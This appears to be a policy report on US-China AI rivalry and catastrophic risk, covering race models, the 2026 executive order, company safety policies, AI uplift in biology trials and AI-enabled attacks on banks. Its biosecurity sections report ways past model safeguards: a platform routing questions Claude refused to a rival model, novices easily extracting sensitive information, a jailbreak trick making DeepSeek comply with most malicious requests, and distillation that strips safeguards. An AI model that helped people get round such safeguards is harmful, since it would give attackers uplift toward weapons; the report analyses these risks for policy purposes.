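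There may also be no dilemma. If caution made a country lose 1 point instead of 3 in the first example, each country would be careful whatever its rival did, because its own share of the benefit would make up for the loss. Blocking a model's answers to questions about dangerous viruses may be like this, since the country would give up fairly little and its own citizens would be among the victims of an outbreak. It would give up far more by holding back a frontier model for six months. Competition could therefore weaken only some safeguards.

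### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

The example leaves out who is ahead and what each side knows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that includes both. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

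A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than another team winning. But each of the *n* teams already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the cut also adds ε/*n* to the team's chance of causing a disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that value is above 1. The balance point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

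Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for two other cases as well, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
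| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when the technology rewards skill over risk-taking. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the danger is greatest if second place is close, because the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity, which has a value of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one that is 0.9 ahead accepts 10 per cent.

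These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and it is hard to believe that either government would regard the other's lead as no better than a catastrophe. In the model, the winner's own system causes the disaster, which fits a loss of control better than a terrorist's misuse of a released AI model.

The result about information also depends on the model's assumptions. *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2024) models a similar race between states and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. States compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities, but they cut safety drastically when they discover a narrow one. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead is enough to decide the race, because the second effect then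 outweighs the first.

Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that overestimates its rival's progress may take unnecessary risks to get ahead. Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany was nowhere near completing one. The race with Germany had started the project, yet work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb that July.

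The effect of sharing information between Washington and Beijing may depend on whether it concerns safety or who is ahead. Sharing methods for testing AI systems, as Bessent has proposed, could reassure each country about the other's precautions. But if they also shared the test results, they could learn that the race is close, which in either model of the race may lead the country that is ahead to take fewer precautions.

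### When the country behind is the dangerous one

A close race is not always the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a technology that could give one of them a decisive military or political advantage.

Each state starts at a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology it knows how to build. Deploying a more powerful version raises a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by *e*, which is always less than 1, so both would rather lose than have a disaster. One disaster Stafford and colleagues consider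 is a weapon of mass destruction reaching a terrorist group.

Much of the outcome depends on the state that is behind. If it is far behind, or if losing would not hurt it much, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. If it is hostile and has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology, it gambles on a system it doesn't yet understand. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the other side causes a disaster. In this second case, the danger falls when the trailing state draws level, because it can then get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a race in which a runner who is far behind gives up, one who is level has too much to lose by cheating, and one who is slightly behind can win only by cheating.

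Their other unexpected result is that safer technology can cause more disasters. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, both hold off while one is ahead and choose a weaker, safer version if they draw level. So a safety improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would lead both states to deploy their most powerful version at every stage, making a disaster more likely overall. Improvements beyond that point do lower the danger. The same effect could undermine an exchange of safety research between the two countries if the research made risky systems only slightly safer.

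China seems to be behind but still able to compete, which makes the American chip controls hard to judge. They might set China back so far that it stops competing to build the most dangerous systems, or they might leave it close enough to take risks to catch up and make it more hostile. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to justify widening or narrowing the gap, and think that reducing enmity may work better. When their model has more than one equilibrium, they study the safest, so real outcomes could be more dangerous than their results suggest.

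In both models, enmity never makes a race safer, though the models give different results for close races. This gives some support to ordinary diplomacy, including talks that produce no limits. Agreement may also be possible without outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, however, the bargain works only for certain sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. The White House currently holds that whoever wins at AI wins everything, which would be about as large a prize as one could put into the model.

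### The executive order of 2026

In the best-documented American test of whether competition increases risk-taking, Trump postponed an executive order in May 2026, citing the US lead over China. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, but called it off about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the fear that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead.

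Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and trusted partners could find and fix security flaws. If concern about China could stop even this limited, voluntary step, it would presumably be a greater obstacle to a mandatory rule.

But Trump signed most of it 12 days later. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the Washington lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes, a shorter review period and a small alteration to the chain of consultation. The signed order allows up to 30 days of access, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called it "practically the same document". The order was weaker than the draft in one respect but stronger than anything the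 administration had previously accepted. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated it as a major change of direction.

Business interests also make it unclear how much of the delay was about China. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played leading parts in the lobbying against the order. A company that wants lighter rules has a reason to mention China whether or not it is worried about China. On the other side, Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had just asked for mandatory tests. The episode shows that the China argument can delay a safeguard and scale it back, but it is much weaker evidence that the argument can defeat a safeguard with strong domestic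 support.

For the pandemic argument, the order's scope matters more than the 60 days it lost. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for review by testing their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was very good at virology but only moderately good at hacking could go unreviewed. The draft also focused on cybersecurity, so rivalry with China does not explain the gap.

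### What the companies promise if their rivals don't follow

Company safety policies give more direct evidence, because two of the leading developers address their competitors' behavior in them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has the plainest clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

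Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. An executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, as in the worked example, if one developer paused while the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

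So far, competition has weakened promises about expensive future measures more than the safeguards now meant to stop terrorists from misusing closed models. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against help with known biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do, including filters on the model's answers and constant testing for ways around them. For models that could help a well-funded team design a new weapon, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. But it only recommends, for all developers, a higher standard under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or defeat its safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

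Anthropic also promises restraint in two situations. If it has clear evidence that all its competitors with very advanced models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, and will delay its own work until it can. It also promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. A player in a problem of trust behaves this way. Keeping these promises depends on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

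Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested, according to Semafor, that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses apply to any competitor, so an American one could trigger them as easily as a Chinese one. American law could therefore remove much of the competitive pressure without Beijing's involvement. China still has an indirect but important role, because companies say they need common rules before they can be more cautious, and opponents of such rules say they would benefit China.

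### Evidence from China

It is harder to tell whether rivalry has made China less careful, because Chinese officials seldom explain in public why they softened or dropped a rule. The closest parallel to the American order is China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The April draft required generated content to be true and accurate. In the final text, regulators asked companies to take steps to improve accuracy, and they put more emphasis on encouraging innovation. Competition with the United States may have contributed to the change, but so may a weak economy and complaints from Chinese companies that the draft was impossible to obey.

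Even after that, China had binding rules that the United States government had not matched. Companies whose public chatbots can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules exist mainly to control political content, and they do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. They therefore show that Beijing will slow its companies for a purpose it cares about, even in a race, but not that it would do so to prevent a pandemic. Z.AI's joint framework for managing the risks of open-weight models is closer to that purpose, but it is voluntary.

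Chinese reactions to the American order suggest why trust would be hard to build. Wang Daning (2026), writing in the military newspaper China Defence News, accepted that the order dealt with real security risks and called it a compromise between innovation and safety. But he also described it as a way to export American safety standards, restrict access to a small group of approved partners and build an AI "military-industrial complex". If officials in Beijing read it the same way, an American safeguard could make them more suspicious instead of persuading them that the United States was being careful.

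### Caution without a treaty

The most striking evidence against the mechanism is that Anthropic, one of the companies that wrote it into a policy, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have paused its releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also calls for American laws to slow the most advanced development.

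The pause is only days old, and a company can stop releasing models to the public while it continues to train them. Anthropic may also feel able to wait because it is near the front, which would fit Armstrong and colleagues' finding that developers with a comfortable lead take fewer risks. Even so, the pause is costly, and no treaty or American law required it.

Governments have acted too. The US Commerce Department has agreements with leading developers to test their models before release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Those rules apply to a company that is racing Chinese rivals, and California and the EU adopted them without waiting for China to accept the same ones.

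A treaty between the two governments would not end the commercial race, because the same companies would still compete for customers in each country. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, risk depends on the number of teams as well as the enmity between them. If the treaty capped only the largest training runs, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese counterparts would still compete to be first to release models trained below the cap. To relieve the pressure to release first, both governments would have to impose the same safety requirements on every developer at home.

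## Could AI lead to an engineered pandemic in this period?

Even with an AI model that knows a great deal of biology, someone who wanted to start a pandemic would still have to obtain a living pathogen that spreads between people, and the pathogen would have to leave the laboratory. In trials, AI clearly helped people with the desk work, but there were only weak signs that it helped them at the laboratory bench. However, the bench trials used models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models give better advice.

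Toxins and chemical weapons can kill many people, but they fall outside this question because they can't spread from person to person. AI companies often rate chemical and biological risks together, so a warning that covers both may be only weak evidence of pandemic risk.

### Three routes to an outbreak

Most of the public debate concerns a terrorist or other non-state actor who asks a general-purpose AI model for help. A model could find and explain published research, draft a plan and suggest why an experiment had failed. The attacker would still need a laboratory, materials bought without attracting notice, and weeks or months of delicate work. The attacker would also have to find out whether the product was dangerous, which an amateur may not be able to do.

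A government weapons programme already has scientists, equipment and money, so AI would speed up its work more than it would supply basic skills. AI could help researchers choose between designs, analyse data and write software, but they would still have to test, produce and contain the organism, which takes time. The government would also need a reason to want a contagious weapon, which could infect its own population. According to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state.

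A laboratory accident could start a pandemic without anyone intending harm. If, for illustration, each risky research project had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting an outbreak, a hundred such projects would cause one outbreak every ten years on average. If AI lowered the cost of planning and analysis enough to double the number of projects, there would be one every five years, even if no laboratory became more careless. The cost of training, containment and inspection would not fall as fast. Many virologists think an accident of this kind, involving a laboratory strain or a vaccine trial, started the 1977 flu pandemic.

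### What scientists have used Claude for

Evidence about real use is rare because only AI companies can see how people use their models, and they seldom publish what they see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used its model Claude for research that could also help develop a weapon. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

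Three of the cases involved viruses. In May 2026, Claude's safety filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Their request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

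Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A customer of a resale service got more help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The filters allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The remaining two cases involved toxins.

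These cases are stronger evidence of demand for AI help with biology than of danger. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not think the cases point to an imminent attack. They suggest a risk of accidents at least as much as a risk of weapons development, since a well-meaning scientist who plans risky experiments faster also creates a hazard. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, and Anthropic would itself run the trusted-user programmes that it concludes are the only safe way to offer its strongest biology features.

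### Trials with novices

RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known early experiment on uplift in January 2024. Twelve teams of three people spent up to seven weeks planning a large biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, while others also had a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI got a similar result that year with 50 biologists and 50 students. Their answers were slightly better with GPT-4, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

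Written and computing exercises with newer models have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of security-relevant biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy did the written tests, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the computing tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. About nine in ten reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

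The multiple makes the novices sound more competent than they were. The newsletter post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so people with AI still got most answers wrong. The ratio of those figures is nearer 3.4, so the larger reported multiple presumably comes from a statistical model. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

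Hands-on trials test whether someone with AI can do the work, not just describe it. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in 2025 with ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory of this kind. The group with AI did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial by the American non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together resemble the work of producing a virus. The virus was harmless. Half the participants had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them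 which supplies to pick.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

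So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks. Their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold rise. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a huge effect, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

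The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had an equipped laboratory, ready supplies and simplified tasks that they did not have to combine into one project. A terrorist would have to obtain the laboratory and supplies and make all the steps work together. But participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue past eight weeks, restrictions a terrorist might not face.

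Specialists had expected more from both groups. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. The forecasts were that 12 per cent would finish the central tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. (The survey also asked how the results changed people's views of biological risk in general.)

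### Did the novices fail, or did the models?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models were also at fault for the Active Site result. Many people read that result as proof that practical skill was the barrier. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having asked for the right pieces, but many of them had asked for others as well and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked.

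Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21 per cent of the 56 participants but 41 per cent of the 29 who chose correctly, so the lab work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. The higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because those 29 may also have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. It is reasonable to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the trial with those models, but the old data can't be used to estimate its size.

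### What a test score shows about an attack

AI models passed most specialists on written tests some time ago. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI. The questions were deliberately hard. Experts averaged about 22 per cent and o3 scored about 44 per cent, so o3 was still wrong more often than right. A novice would be more likely than an expert to act on the wrong answers, because an expert might notice the errors.

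A test also covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. If a project has five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If AI raises one step to 90 per cent, the total rises only to about 6 per cent, but if it raises all five, the total rises to 59 per cent. These numbers are invented and real steps are not independent, but the example shows why a high score on one skill may change an attacker's chances little, while steady progress on many skills at once could raise them a great deal.

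Experts who use AI start with fewer weak steps. In a 2026 trial for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written plan with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. Assessors did not consider even the best plan fully workable. This trial, too, was on paper, and little published evidence shows what happens when experts use such help in a laboratory.

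Some newer tests therefore measure what a model can do as well as what it knows. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven models access to specialist biology software that people normally need training to use. Many of the models chose a suitable tool about 80 per cent of the time when the question was abstract, but all did worse when it was part of a realistic project. They could run the software, but most could not do so consistently. The tools themselves are also a worry, because the second International AI Safety Report found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

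OpenAI's latest tests come closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, the model carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. But a simulation leaves out the spilled samples and contaminated dishes that cause beginners to fail.

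EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both its GPT-6.2 models, launched on November 17, as High for biological and chemical capability. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI can assign the rating, which triggers stronger safeguards, without proof. When it first did so, for ChatGPT agent in 2025, it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Anthropic also described the stronger protections it added to Claude Opus 4 that year as a precaution. Google judged in late 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's comparable threshold.

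Anthropic has since become more definite, and now thinks that Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment. It still considers the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". These judgements are compatible because a model can be capable of giving significant help even if very few people try to make such weapons and filters usually block their requests.

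Outside testers have found that the newest models are highly capable but not a sudden jump from earlier ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge tests. The results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) were mixed compared with earlier models. The main finding of that report was that an early version of Astra rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when OpenAI's separate filters were turned off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

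Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models answer biology questions better than before but still struggle with one complete design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

### The case for doubt

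MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an otherwise alarming article, acknowledges that many scientists think present precautions are adequate. It opens with an AI that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, but these were chemicals that existed only on a computer, and they could not have started an epidemic.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from past weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, but its several attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Soviet biological weapons programme succeeded, but it had thousands of scientists and the support of a state. Scholars who have studied these programmes attribute much of the difference to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by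 working alongside someone who already has it.

Motive is another obstacle. Most terrorists want to frighten an enemy or win a cause, and guns and bombs do that more reliably. Nobody can confine a pandemic to an enemy, so it would also kill the group's own supporters. Very few people would still want one, and they would also have to be patient, organised and able to keep a secret.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and a whole procedure in weeks or months, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years. Basic skill is common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and each year thousands of secondary-school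 and university students enter an international competition to engineer organisms. Jia and colleagues also argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skill. This claim is central to the dispute, but outsiders can't easily check it because publishing the evidence would reveal the route.

Aum's failure also offers limited reassurance, because the cult made mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, and AI models are especially good at giving advice. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, suggest that a trained scientist can have the motive for an attack. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory. Such insiders are rare, but they have the skill that a novice lacks.

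The sceptics are probably right about complete beginners using 2025 models, but their case is weaker for people with some training. The Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and a malicious biology graduate would start well ahead of its participants. Biology graduates far outnumber experts in dangerous viruses, so AI that moved even a small share of these graduates towards expert level would considerably increase the number of capable people. Tests of a model cannot measure whether any of them would want to use that ability.

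### American safeguards and Chinese models

An attacker will look for the most capable model that lacks effective safeguards, whichever country it comes from. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American closed models by some months. An American company that withholds a dangerous ability may therefore delay its spread by only months, unless Chinese developers also withhold it.

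Copying may shorten the delay, because developers can train one model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude without permission since February 2026, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The seven include Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Anthropic's research suggests that a copy can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the exchanges contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over. The copy does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies and would like Washington to act against them, but its technical claim is plausible.

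When a closed model refuses a request, users can try another system. In a test by Lee and colleagues, closed models often blocked tasks involving viruses, including tasks a legitimate scientist might set. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls the search for the least restrictive system in either country "safety arbitrage", and proposes common American and Chinese limits on models' answers about biology. The platform that redirected questions refused by Claude already did this, though Anthropic does not say which company's model received them. In a response published with Chan's essay, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian adds that AI design tools are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily. On that view, matching the two countries' filters would address only part of the problem.

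Refusals offer less protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can train them away. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute showed in 2025 that small models trained this way resisted later attempts to teach them the missing biology. But the method can't stop a model from using information its user already has, and no one has yet shown that it works on the largest models.

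Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become before they release it. In 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology. The copy was weaker than OpenAI's best closed model and only slightly stronger than existing open models, most of them Chinese, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. If developers judge each release by how much it adds to existing open models, each may look safe while the abilities available to everyone keep rising.

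In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 American and Chinese models against two thresholds, a yellow line for caution and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line in any area, but in biology and chemistry the lab could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and it called for more detailed study. American companies had just reached a similar conclusion about their own models.

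The US government's main published comparison covered security in general rather than biology. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. But the test is more than a year old, and it measured how often the models complied rather than the quality of their answers.

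The US and China both make it a crime to develop a biological weapon, but neither appears to have a national law that bars developers from releasing an AI model because it could help someone develop one. The American executive order of June 2026 selects models by their hacking ability, not their ability to help with biology. California does require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also sees federal gaps in the screening of DNA orders and the control of risky pathogen research.

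China's biosecurity law, in force since 2021, covers laboratories and biotechnology research. The country's official AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons, but the framework is only guidance, whereas China's rules on political content in chatbots are binding. The US and Chinese governments have both recognised the danger in writing but left most of the precautions to companies.

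### Help for the defence

AI can also help detect and respond to outbreaks. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), thinks AI is fundamentally changing public health work, including surveillance for new diseases. Software can search news reports, hospital records and genetic data faster than people can. Researchers also use AI to predict protein shapes, which helps them design vaccines and drugs.

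Covid-19 suggests that detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines quickly is not enough to stop a pandemic. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to scan for outbreaks, alerted its clients to the cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, but the disease still spread around the world. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Trials, manufacturing and approval took almost all of that time, and an AI model that could design a better vaccine within hours would not have shortened them much.

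## Could AI cause an economic catastrophe in this period?

A large financial loss becomes a systemic crisis only if it spreads until the wider economy suffers. In October 1987, American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day, but banks kept lending and no recession followed. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by almost four-fifths between 2000 and 2002, after the internet boom, but the recession was mild. Losses on American mortgages in 2007 and 2008 were smaller, but banks had bought those loans with borrowed money and owed a great deal to one another. When some banks looked unable to repay their debts, others stopped lending, and US unemployment doubled to 10 per cent.

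AI might help start an economic crisis by finding software flaws for attackers to exploit, by causing trading programs to sell at the same time, or by attracting more investment than it can repay. Ferguson also thinks the AI race could provoke a conflict over Taiwan, which would do its economic damage mainly through trade.

Mass job loss would happen more slowly, giving governments more time to respond. Ferguson cites a fictional scenario by Citrini Research in which American unemployment passes 10 per cent by June 2028, compared with 4 per cent in November 2026.

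### Attacks on banks, payments and shared software

Banks settle most of what they owe each other through a few central systems. If one of these stopped, a bank expecting money might be unable to make its own payments, and others might hold on to their cash in case the same happened to them. Companies would be late with wages and bills. Banks plan for stoppages of a few hours, but one lasting days would be much more dangerous, especially if attackers had altered records so that nobody could be sure who owed what.

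An attacker could disrupt many banks without breaking into the central system, because they depend on the same suppliers and software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. It was an accident, and most services recovered within days. A deliberate attack on a shared supplier could spread the same way, while the attacker worked to prevent recovery.

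In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos turned this from a specialist worry into a matter for finance ministers. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. On April 7, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury to warn them about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports. (Many of the bankers were in Washington anyway.)

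Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, early access to Mythos so they could look for flaws in their own systems. This gave some defenders a head start. Ferguson sees it as a threat to Anthropic's rivals disguised as a precaution, which may be partly true. In May, British authorities told financial firms to prepare to fix many more flaws, much faster, and to check that they could recover from an attack.

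The most detailed official assessment is in the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. It draws on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the newest models broke into two simulated company networks that no earlier model had fully defeated. In another exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a problem that took a human expert about 12 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the tests don't show whether a model could get into the network of a large bank, which has staff watching for intruders, and stay there unnoticed.

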